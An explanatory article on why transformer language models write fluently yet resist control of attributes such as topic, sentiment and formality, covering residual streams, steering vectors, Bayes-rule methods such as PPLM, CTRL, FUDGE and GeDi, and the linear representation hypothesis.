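# Why transformer language models write fluently yet resist simple control of attributes such as topic and sentiment

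## What hidden states are and what it means to control an attribute

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A program can generate text of any length by repeatedly picking one of the probable next tokens, appending it and running the model again. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Developers first train them to predict the next token in very large collections of text, and this training alone makes them write fluently.

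Transformer language models write fluently but have no direct setting for attributes of the text, such as its topic, sentiment, formality or the emotion it expresses. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) observed that "users cannot easily control particular aspects of the generated text". *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) likewise called it difficult to switch topic or sentiment without changing the model's architecture or training it further. Both papers described models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Coarse control by prompt is now routine, and a user who asks a current assistant for a formal, cheerful letter about a blocked drain will normally get one. A prompt is less obviously suited to making the letter a fifth more formal without changing anything else.

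Steering is another way to set an attribute. It changes the numbers inside the model while it runs, usually by adding one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to them, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Sometimes the text shifts as intended, but it can also show no visible change or become incoherent. This raises the questions of why a model that writes so well is hard to control, and why adding the same vector for every prompt ever works. The second is perhaps stranger, because so much computation lies between the added vector and the next word.

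### One token's way through the network

Before a transformer can process a word, a program called a tokenizer turns it into a number. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of "cat" becoming token 1777. The model uses this number to look up a row in a large learned table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that all later computation starts from. It had 512 entries in the original transformer and can have thousands or tens of thousands in large models. The original design also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, since otherwise the order of the words would be lost.

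The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, six in the original decoder and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on:

x_mid = x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. A 30-layer model processing a 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,000 hidden states, one for each token after each layer. Whatever one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it, which suggests how a vector added from outside the model could have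 lasting effects.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. Consider "The film was not good". If the hidden state at "good" is to reflect a negative verdict, something has to arrive there from "not". An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to obtain three shorter vectors:

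- The query, at the token now receiving information, encodes what sort of token would be relevant to it.
- The key, at each token that might supply information, encodes what sort of token it is.
- The value, also at the supplying token, holds the content that the head will copy.

The head takes the dot product of the query at "good" with the key at each token up to and including "good", multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the key, then converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the tokens' values, and another matrix brings the average back to full width so that it can be added to the residual stream. If "not" gets a weight of 0.8, most of the average at "good" comes from the value at "not".

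Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what it is. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, which matters for steering. A vector added to one token's hidden state enters all three computations in the layers above. It can change which earlier tokens this token draws on (through the query), how much later tokens draw on this one (through the key), and what they receive from it (through the value). Since no token receives anything from the tokens after it, keys and values are also the only route by which the change can reach later positions within the network. Dathathri and colleagues used this route in 2019, altering the stored keys and values but not the other hidden activations.

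The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the function sets negative entries to zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which each entry of the intermediate vector acts as a detector for some pattern and, when it responds, adds its own vector to the residual stream. Because of the non-linear function, doubling the block's input need not double its output, so the effect of an added vector on later layers is hard to work out by hand.

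Modern models also rescale a copy of the hidden state to a standard size before each block processes it. The running sum keeps its length, but each block responds mostly to the hidden state's direction. Adding a vector much smaller than the hidden state will hardly change that direction, while adding a much larger one will obscure most of the information already there.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

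p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens could follow "The cat", "sleeps", "jumps" and "reads", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the final hidden state is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, Ferrando and colleagues can also write each logit as a sum of contributions from every attention head and feed-forward block, setting aside the final rescaling. No step in this process has a separate setting for formality or mood, and a formal letter results from several hundred separate draws.

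Some recent models modify or replace the simple running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers with weights that depend on the input. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) discusses a design that replaces the fixed sum with a learned weighted mixture of earlier blocks' outputs. In such models it is less obvious which vector a steering method should change. Most steering research has used models with the plain sum.

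### Three kinds of attribute

What counts as control depends on the kind of attribute. Some attributes are binary, such as whether a reply is valid JSON (a strict data format) or contains an emoji. A steering method only has to switch such an attribute on or off, and any check of the output has a yes-or-no answer.

Formality and sentiment, by contrast, come in degrees. Ideally, adding a little more of a formality vector would make the text a little more formal. Braun treats this as a property that a direction in the space of hidden states may or may not have, and warns that beyond some point, moving further along the direction may change the meaning very little.

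Other attributes have values that come in an order, such as years, or in a cycle, such as the days of the week. Asking for "more weekday" makes no sense, since a user who wants Thursday wants one value out of seven. Pushing a hidden state in a straight line also suits a cycle badly, because a straight line away from Monday never returns to Monday. Weekdays do lie on a circle in the hidden states of language models, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. Moving a hidden state along it changed the model's behaviour in steps. So even an attribute with a simple geometric order may not have usable values in between.

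Topic does not fit neatly into this scheme because it has many values and no natural order. The same is true of animals and countries, which Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) use in *MAxBench*, alongside days and years, to test steering on many-valued concepts. They note that one direction is often enough for a binary concept, such as whether a model refuses a request, but that it is unclear what shape to look for when a concept has many values. In practice, researchers often reduce topic to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply mentions machine learning.

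### Adding a vector

The commonest form of steering is additive. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. The layers above then process h' as they would any other hidden state. A negative α pushes the opposite way, and α = 0 gives back the original model. The operation is less alien to a transformer than it may look, because attention and feed-forward blocks also act by adding vectors to the residual stream. But a block computes its vector afresh from the context, whereas v stays the same whatever the text is about.

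The usual way to find v is the mean difference: the average hidden state over texts that have the attribute, minus the average over texts that lack it. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two formal texts give the hidden states (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two informal texts give (1, 2) and (3, 4). The formal average is (5, 2) and the informal average is (2, 3), so

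v = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1)

If a new text has the hidden state (2, 2), steering with α = 1 moves that state to (5, 1), with α = 0.5 to (3.5, 1.5), and with α = −1 to (−1, 3).

The −1 in the second entry may reflect an unwanted difference between the two groups. Suppose the first entry tracks formality and the second tracks sentence length. Then the formal examples happened to have shorter sentences, and steering with v will shorten sentences as well as make them more formal. A mean difference includes every average difference between the groups, wanted or not. This problem is harder to spot in a real model because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, nothing in the residual stream ties a single entry to a single meaning.

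The effect of a given α depends on the lengths of v and the hidden state. In the example, v has a length of about 3.2 and the hidden state (2, 2) a length of about 2.8, so α = 1 adds a vector longer than the hidden state. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) scale v to a length of one and multiply α by the length of the current hidden state, which makes α a proportion of that length. Appapogu and colleagues instead blend the hidden state with a target point s, as h' = (1 − α)h + αs, so α = 1 replaces the hidden state at that position with s.

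Whether steering has worked depends on the text the model produces. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts outcomes into three groups, using the example of a model that is asked what machine learning is and steered towards emojis. If the vector is too weak, the answer is correct but has no emojis. If steering succeeds, the answer is correct and includes emojis. If the vector is too strong, the answer becomes a row of emojis. Success therefore requires both the attribute and a coherent reply, and as α rises the share of successes first grows and then shrinks. An attribute that is easy to check is not necessarily easy to steer. On the small model Gemma-2-2B-it, across the strengths tested, mean-difference vectors succeeded in about 12% of cases for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, against about 30% for behaviours such as asking a clarifying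 question.

### Detecting an attribute and measuring a change

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a hidden state. It usually multiplies each entry of the state by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. For the four invented texts, a probe with weights (1, −1) and a threshold of 1 labels a text formal if the first entry minus the second exceeds 1. This rule classifies all four correctly, and no other straight boundary leaves a wider gap between the two groups. Fan and colleagues also use the weights of trained probes as steering vectors. On two of their three models, these vectors needed strengths roughly twenty times larger than mean-difference vectors did to have comparable effects.

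The probe's vector (1, −1) and the mean difference (3, −1) come from the same four texts but point in different directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Here it is 4 / (√10 × √2), or about 0.89.

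To compare a model's predictions before and after steering, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose the original model gives "sleeps" and "jumps" a probability of 0.5 each, and the steered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the steered distribution P from the original Q is then about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.22, so the order matters. A large divergence is evidence that the vector changed the next-token probabilities, but the change may be unrelated to the intended attribute.

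## Why a model that writes fluently does not offer control for free

Pre-training fits one probability distribution, which gives every possible text x a probability p(x). The model builds this probability up one token at a time:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Each factor is the softmax output for the token that came next, and it roughly measures how well that token fits the text before it. A text reads fluently when every word fits in this way, so a model that predicts the next token well also writes fluently.

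Control needs a different distribution, p(x|a), the probability of a text given that it has the attribute a. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), defines the task the same way but also requires that quality not suffer. Ordinary training text has no labels for a. Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021) point out in *Attribute Alignment* that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could continue "The issue focused on" very well but had no way to accept "positive" or "business" as a second input.

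Bayes' rule connects the two distributions:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the product of the two terms must be rescaled to make the probabilities of all texts sum to one. The new term, p(a|x), is the probability that a finished text x has the attribute, and an ordinary classifier can supply it. Control should otherwise preserve the model's preferences. If two texts are equally likely to be positive and the model originally gave one twice the probability of the other, the formula keeps that ratio. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) gives the example of translation from Spanish, where a more formal English sentence is worthless if it has lost the meaning of the original.

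A program can control a fluent model with a classifier by generating whole texts and discarding those that fail the classifier, a procedure called rejection sampling, but the rarer the attribute, the more attempts this takes. If a third of the model's texts are positive, getting a positive one takes three attempts on average, but an attribute found in one text in 10,000 takes 10,000. In an extreme case, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million passages from GPT-2 and found essentially no correct rhyming couplets in iambic pentameter.

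### The sum over continuations

It would be cheaper to favour the right words while writing. But the program has to commit to one token at a time, and the attribute belongs to the whole text. "The airline lost our luggage" can open a furious complaint or a story about the kind stranger who lent the writer a coat. For a single token, Bayes' rule becomes

p(x_t | x_<t, a) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · p(a | x_≤t)

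where x_<t stands for the tokens so far and x_≤t for the same tokens with the candidate x_t added.

Suppose that after "The journey was" only two words are possible, "long" with probability 0.7 and "worth" with probability 0.3, and that 20% of the texts that continue from "long" turn out positive, against 60% of those that continue from "worth". Multiplying each word's probability by its share of positive texts gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "long" and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "worth". Dividing each by their total, 0.32, gives the words' probabilities in a positive text, 0.44 for "long" and 0.56 for "worth". "Worth" is now the more likely word, but "long" is still a good choice because many happy travel stories begin that way, so a method that banned gloomy-sounding words would be too strict.

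One pass through the network yields the 0.7 and the 0.3. The 20% and the 60% are another matter, because each is a sum over everything the model might write next:

p(a | x_≤t) = Σ p(x_>t | x_≤t) · p(a | x)

Here x_>t is one possible continuation, x is the complete text that results, and the sum runs over all continuations. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls the result the expected attribute probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 20 tokens still to write, the sum has 50,000^20 terms, or about 10^94. Very simple attributes have the same problem. In an example from *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), finding the probability that a text ends in the word "love" requires a sum over every text that could lead up to it. The calculation stays intractable even when the classifier is a single artificial neuron.

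So the model's distribution and a classifier together determine the missing numbers exactly, but the model does not output them. These hardness results concern exact answers, and a decent estimate can take much less computation. A program could write 100 trial continuations after "worth" and count the positive ones, and their share would usually be within about five percentage points of the true 60%. Doing this for 200 candidate words would take 20,000 continuations for every token of the final text. If one text in 10,000 has the attribute, most batches of 100 would contain no example. Weng and colleagues object to sampling methods because of the computation they require and their unreliability for rare attributes.

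A few attributes are simple to control because they depend on one kind of token. Sentence length, for example, depends on full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. In *Efficient and Training-Free Control of Language Generation*, Wu and Sun (2022) controlled it by replacing the total probability p of these marks with p^tan(πΓ/2), where Γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At Γ = 0.5, which leaves p unchanged, a small GPT-2 wrote sentences averaging 38 words. The average fell to 13 words at Γ = 0.1 and rose to 96 at Γ = 1.

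Even here the intervention can go badly wrong. At Γ = 0.1, a full stop with a probability of one in a thousand rises to about one in three, even where it makes little sense. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 57 to 6,844. It fell to about 17 when Wu and Sun first removed the least probable tokens, which together held the last fifth of the total probability. No single token marks topic or sentiment the way a full stop marks the end of a sentence, so controlling them is hard without some approximation of the sum.

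### Plug and Play Language Models

PPLM, a method that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2019, takes both terms of Bayes' rule from existing parts. A pre-trained GPT-2 with 345 million parameters supplies p(x), and a very small attribute model supplies a substitute for p(a|x). PPLM is a precursor of present-day steering, but it computes a new change for every token.

When GPT-2 is about to produce a token, it holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer. Call this store H. PPLM first runs the network forwards and lets the attribute model score the outcome. It then runs backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, but applies it to H. This yields a gradient g, which records for each number in H how much the score would rise if that number rose slightly. The program moves the stored numbers a little way in that direction:

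ΔH ← ΔH + η · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here η is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and γ controls how strongly that length affects the step. After three to ten such steps, the network runs forwards again with H + ΔH in place of H, and the program draws a token from the new probabilities. The cycle then repeats for the next token. Dathathri and colleagues describe the effect as a gradual reinterpretation of the past, meaning the text so far.

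Left to itself, this procedure soon finds strings that please the attribute model and are no longer language. Two safeguards hold it back. The first adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and the original next-token probabilities to the objective, with a weight of 0.01, so that each step also pays for straying from GPT-2's own predictions. The second, which the paper calls fusion, mixes the two distributions just before the draw:

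p_final ∝ p_altered^w · p_original^(1−w)

with w usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Take w = 0.9 and a word that the altered network has pushed from 0.0001 up to 0.1. Fusion cuts it to about 0.05 before rescaling, whereas a word with a probability of 0.1 in both distributions keeps its 0.1. A word that GPT-2 considered absurd therefore needs a much stronger push to get through.

For topics, the attribute model is a list of words. The science list includes "astronomy", "atom", "weather" and "weigh", and the score is the log of the total probability that the next token is on the list. For sentiment, the attribute model is a single-layer classifier, in effect a probe, applied to the average of the model's final-layer outputs for the text so far. It has roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, and Dathathri and colleagues trained it on labelled sentences from film reviews. Its input includes the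 next token, which the program has not chosen yet, so they feed the network an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their current probabilities.

Both versions avoid the sum over continuations by looking only one token ahead. The word list rewards choosing a science word next, and the classifier rewards a text that would look positive after one more word. This one-step check is a crude substitute for the 20% and the 60% in the earlier example, and there was no guarantee that it would produce more than a few scattered keywords.

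### What the raters found

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants of GPT-2: the unchanged model, one with reranking, one with altered hidden states, and one with both. In reranking, the program writes ten samples, discards repetitive ones and keeps those with the best attribute score. For topic, the researchers collected 420 passages per variant, from seven topics and 20 openings such as "In summary". For sentiment, they collected 90 per variant, from 15 openings such as "The potato". Human raters saw the passages in pairs and marked which showed the attribute, with "both" and "neither" as options. The raters also scored fluency from 1 to 5.

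| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranked | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Hidden states changed | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 | 18.9% | 3.67 |

The paper's running text swaps the first two topic figures, but its results for single topics support the order given here. Weighted decoding, the last row, directly raises the probabilities of suitable words without changing the hidden states. Its scores come from separate comparisons with the full method, which scored 47.8% on topic and 61.1% on sentiment in them.

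Altering the hidden states quadrupled the average share of passages on topic and reduced fluency only slightly. The gain varied widely by topic, with religion rising from 5% to 57% and military topics only from 4% to 19%. When the same intervention was used to control sentiment, fluency fell much more, from 3.54 to 2.79, though reranking recovered more than half of that loss. Large step sizes can destroy the text altogether. One passage about potatoes and science decayed into repetitions of the word "experiment" because of how the later layers process a large change.

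Reranking alone added 22 points on sentiment but less than five on topic. Dathathri and colleagues attribute this difference to base rates, since reranking can only select from what the model already writes, and GPT-2 writes negative text quite readily (raters judged 35% of the unchanged passages in the negative half of the test to be negative). Base rates can't be the whole explanation, because in the positive half the base rate was under 4%, lower than the average for topics, and reranking still raised the share of positive passages to 28%.

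The selection rule probably mattered as well. The program kept the best one of ten samples for sentiment, but the best three for topic. If each sample independently has an 11% chance of being on topic, a batch of ten contains about one on-topic passage. With perfect scoring, about 36% of the kept passages would then be on topic if the program kept three per batch, against 69% if it kept one. The actual figure was 15.8%, so the word-list score also seems to have been poor at identifying on-topic passages.

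Weighted decoding did worse than altered hidden states on topic, and the reason is easier to see. The version compared here multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 and then drew from the five most probable tokens. A listed word that starts at 0.0001 rises to about 0.001, which is usually still too low for the top five. Even when a listed word is chosen, the method has not made other words related to the topic more likely. Altered keys and values affect everything the later layers compute, so related words become more likely along with the listed ones. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting meaning inside the network works better than reweighting its output. Their figures are less consistent, since weighted decoding scored 63% on legal topics and the full method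 scored 41%, although these scores came from different pairings.

### Training with the attribute as an input

The CTRL model learns p(x|c) directly, without Bayes' rule, where c is a control code, a label at the start of each training passage. Keskar and colleagues trained the model's 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and took the codes from structure the data already had, such as a passage's source website or a review's star rating. Given the prompt "A knife" and the code for horror, the model writes a scene with a scream and a spider. With the code for reviews, it writes that the knife "is a tool and this one does the job well".

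The code is an ordinary token at the front, so attention can use it at every later position. The model also doesn't have to compute the sum over continuations as it writes. The first words of a five-star review in the training data come from texts that did turn out positive, so a model that learns to predict those words has already accounted for the sum during training. CTRL is good evidence that the transformer design itself is no obstacle to control. In the comparison by Dathathri and colleagues, it performed about as well as PPLM, scoring 50.0% to PPLM's 56.0% on the five topics for which CTRL had a suitable code, and 76.7% to 70.0% on sentiment.

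The drawback is that someone has to choose the codes before training, and each code stands for everything its passages have in common. CTRL's codes for sentiment were ratings on Amazon reviews. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) gave CTRL the openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long, and asked raters to score the positivity of the continuations from 1 to 5. The positive code scored 2.86 and the negative code 2.90, so the codes gave no control over sentiment, and around 30% of the passages resembled Amazon reviews. A short opening such as "The chicken" can easily become a product review, but a book chapter can't, and the codes had little effect on sentiment apart from the review style.

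Yu and colleagues tried to add the missing input after pre-training. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained a small network that converts the hidden states of a word such as "positive" into additional keys and values, which every token of the text can attend to. This method also needs labelled text, and to keep that text's style out of the output, they subtracted what the model predicts when given only the name of the corpus. Models trained on instructions have since let users specify attributes in ordinary language instead of control codes.

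### Guessing how the text will turn out

FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, returns to Bayes' rule and estimates the difficult term. They take complete texts whose attribute is known, make a fragment ending at each token, and label every fragment with the attribute of the *finished* text. A small network trained on these fragments learns to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute. As GPT-2 writes, the program gets this prediction for each of the 200 most probable next tokens, multiplies it by the token's probability, and rescales the results. This is the same calculation as for "long" and "worth", except that the network's estimates replace the 20% and the 60%. For topics, Yang and Klein trained the network on text GPT-2 had written, so it learned how GPT-2's own texts tend to continue.

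Unlike one-step methods, the program favors words that lead to words on the topic list. When writing about space, it chose "a mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the space list, because the phrase leads easily to a mention of "Earth", which was on the list.

Raters judged 74% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, against 45% for PPLM without reranking. In a separate comparison, FUDGE scored 75% and a simple weighted decoder 49%. The weighted decoder therefore stayed on topic about as often as PPLM, but its fluency score was 2.50 out of 5 against PPLM's 4.05, mostly because it kept repeating words from the list. FUDGE also only reweights words, yet it beat both. This undercuts the conclusion that Dathathri and colleagues drew from their own experiment, in which a weighted decoder lost to altered hidden states. That decoder may have lost as much because of its short horizon as because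 of where it intervened.

FUDGE preserved meaning when translating from Spanish but had little control over formality. It raised the average probability that a sentence was formal from 0.41 to 0.48 and kept the overlap with reference translations intact. Passing the translations through a separate style-changing model raised that probability to 0.97 but cut the overlap by more than half. FUDGE did much better on couplets, where it correctly completed 44% of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets and PPLM completed none. Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last hidden layer does not hold metre and rhyme in a form that PPLM's small classifiers can extract.

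Trying out each candidate in a classifier is slow when the classifier is large. Krause and colleagues get around this in GeDi with a second, smaller language model that accepts control codes. They run it twice on the text so far, once with the desired code c and once with the opposite code c̄, and compare the two. If both codes are equally common, the simplest form is

p(c | x_≤t) = p(x_≤t | c) / (p(x_≤t | c) + p(x_≤t | c̄))

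Two passes give this value for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is neutral, and "wonderful" has a probability of 0.02 as the next word under the positive code and 0.005 under the negative one. Then the estimate for "wonderful" is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. If the small model has learned from film reviews, "cinematic" is a likely word under both codes, say 0.01 under each, so its estimate is a neutral 0.5.

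The patterns of the training corpus thus largely cancel out, unlike in CTRL. When Krause and colleagues had their small model write by itself, raters thought that over half of its passages resembled film reviews. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the share fell to 2% for positive text and 7% for negative text. Positivity scores were 3.65 for positive text and 1.98 for negative text, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM. The guided model took 0.095 seconds per token and the unguided one 0.060. PPLM, with its repeated backward passes, took 3.1 seconds per token, or about 13 minutes for a passage of 256 tokens.

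Bayes' rule conditions only on the text being positive, so it provides no natural scale for *how* positive the text should be. To strengthen the effect, Krause and colleagues raise the estimate to a power greater than one. In the earlier example, squaring 0.2 and 0.6 changes the probabilities of "long" and "worth" from the exact rule's 0.44 and 0.56 to 0.21 and 0.79. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) object that such an exponent no longer has a clear probabilistic meaning. It does adjust the strength of the effect, but users have to find the right value by trial and error.

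Weng and colleagues still sum over all possible continuations, but they compute the sum with a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model generates text from a chain of unseen states, each of which depends only on the one before and emits one token. Because all later text depends only on the current state, a program can work backwards from the end and add up all continuations one step at a time. The classifier must also be simple, scoring a text by multiplying one weight per token. Under those two restrictions the sum is exact, and writing takes only about 10% longer.

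The restrictions make the Markov model less sensitive to context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a sentence that begins "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" and "game" much less likely, but the Markov model's predictions barely changed. The paper adds a small component that uses the large model's hidden state to set the starting probabilities of the Markov chain, which then predicts future tokens as before. Perplexity fell by 60% on the next token and by 10 to 15% on whole continuations. In a test of toxic language, the average toxicity score dropped from 0.254 to 0.015. Using a single linear layer as the added component was enough to achieve most of the gain.

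### Where the explanation from probability stops

Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the multiplication into an addition:

log p(x_t | x_<t, a) = log p(x_t | x_<t) + log p(a | x_≤t) + constant

Exact control would therefore add log p(a | x_≤t) to the logit of each candidate token. For "long" and "worth" these additions are log 0.2 and log 0.6, a difference of 1.1 in favour of "worth". The right additions change with every new word. For example, "good" makes a positive review more likely after "The food was" but less likely after "The food was not".

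A fixed steering vector cannot follow such changes if it is added after the last layer. The unembedding turns it into the same bonuses and penalties in every context, apart from the effect of the final rescaling, so it amounts to weighted decoding with a constant list. If the vector is added at a lower layer, the remaining layers combine it with the context, and its effect on "good" can differ between the two sentences. But Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect that effect to be close to the right one. PPLM uses an attribute model and computes a new gradient for each token. Adding a fixed vector involves neither step, nor any estimate of how the text will continue.

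The linear layer of Yidou-Weng and colleagues offers a hint, because one matrix multiplication can extract information about the coming text from a hidden state. But changing that information is a different operation from reading it, and shifting the hidden state along the same directions might change nothing downstream or might change many other things too. To explain why a small addition to the hidden states should shift adjectives, verbs and subject matter together in the same direction, we need to know how the network arranges attributes in those states, and the probabilities don't show that.

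## The view that attributes are directions

The simplest answer is that every attribute has its own direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along the formality direction would make the text more formal, whatever its topic. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, and most work on steering depends on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Many of the papers they reviewed assumed the hypothesis to justify a method and did not test it.

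The hypothesis combines three claims:

- A linear probe can read the attribute off the hidden state.
- Adding a vector to the hidden state changes the attribute and leaves unrelated attributes alone.
- The hidden state is itself a sum of such vectors, one for each concept present in the text.

Suppose a hidden state is twice a formality vector plus three times a weather vector, where the two vectors have length one and are at right angles. Its dot product with the formality vector is 2, so a probe can read the formality. Adding the formality vector once more raises this to 3 and leaves the weather component unchanged. If hidden states are sums of this kind, that would explain why both probes and steering work. But their success doesn't prove that hidden states are such sums, since a probe or a steering vector may also work on hidden states with some other structure.

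Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a network represents all its concepts as directions, from a weak version that covers only some of them. The strong version is false because networks represent some concepts in other ways, such as weekdays, which lie on a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and data. The best evidence for the view comes from particular cases, of which there are now a great many.

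### From word analogies to counterfactual pairs

The idea is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and others found that the word vectors of a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, obeyed a rough arithmetic:

vector("king") − vector("queen") ≈ vector("man") − vector("woman")

If attributes are directions, adding the same gender vector turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Researchers tested such relations by computing vector("king") − vector("man") + vector("woman") and checking whether "queen" was the nearest word. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, passed 75% of the tests in one collection but, as Lee and colleagues recount, fewer than 30% in a larger one called BATS.

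Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the analogy into a definition. They start with counterfactual pairs, which are two possible next words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Each word has an output vector, its column in the unembedding matrix. A concept has a linear representation in this space if subtracting one output vector from the other gives the same direction for every pair. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Gender and language are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

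Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Of these, 22 came from BATS, four were pairs of languages, and one was the contrast between common and rare synonyms. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how much the difference between the two omitted words pointed that way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, real pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. This result is compatible with GloVe's poor score on BATS, because this test only requires a difference to point roughly the right way, while the BATS score requires it to lead to exactly the right word.

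### Why a fixed vector works at the last layer

Let h be the final hidden state, after its last rescaling, and let u_a and u_b be the output vectors of two tokens a and b. Their logits are the dot products h·u_a and h·u_b. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, which cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

log(p_a / p_b) = h·u_a − h·u_b = h·(u_a − u_b)

The left-hand side is the log odds of a against b. Replacing h with h + αv gives

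log(p_a / p_b) = h·(u_a − u_b) + αv·(u_a − u_b)

Because the added term does not contain h, the vector shifts the log odds between any two tokens by the same amount in every context. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. If "queen" had a 10% chance against "king", it now has about a 45% chance. In a context where "queen" would be absurd, with a 1 in 10,000 chance, its chance remains below 1 in 1,000. A moderate shift can therefore affect the choice between plausible words while keeping very unlikely words unlikely, which helps to explain how steering can change a text without ruining it.

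Choosing v takes some care. Take an invented vocabulary of four words with two-entry output vectors:

| Word | Output vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (2, 1) |
| King | (0, 1) |
| Queen | (2, 2) |

The gender difference is (2, 1) for both pairs, and the difference for a capital letter is (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) shifts gender by 2 and capitalisation by 0, since these are its dot products with the two differences. Adding the gender difference itself would change both attributes. Its dot product with (2, 1) is 5, so "queen" becomes more likely relative to "king", but its dot product with (0, 1) is 1, so "King" also becomes more likely relative to "king".

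Park and colleagues propose finding such vectors with a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. Training does not favor the dot product, because stretching all the output vectors along one direction and applying the matching inverse change to the hidden states would change the angles between concepts but leave every probability the same. Park and colleagues look for a rule under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how strongly their entries vary together across the vocabulary. Multiplying a concept's difference vector by the inverse of this matrix gives the vector to add. For the four words above, (2, 1) becomes (2, 0), which points the same way as (1, 0).

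This freedom to stretch the space is one reason the hypothesis is hard to state precisely. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

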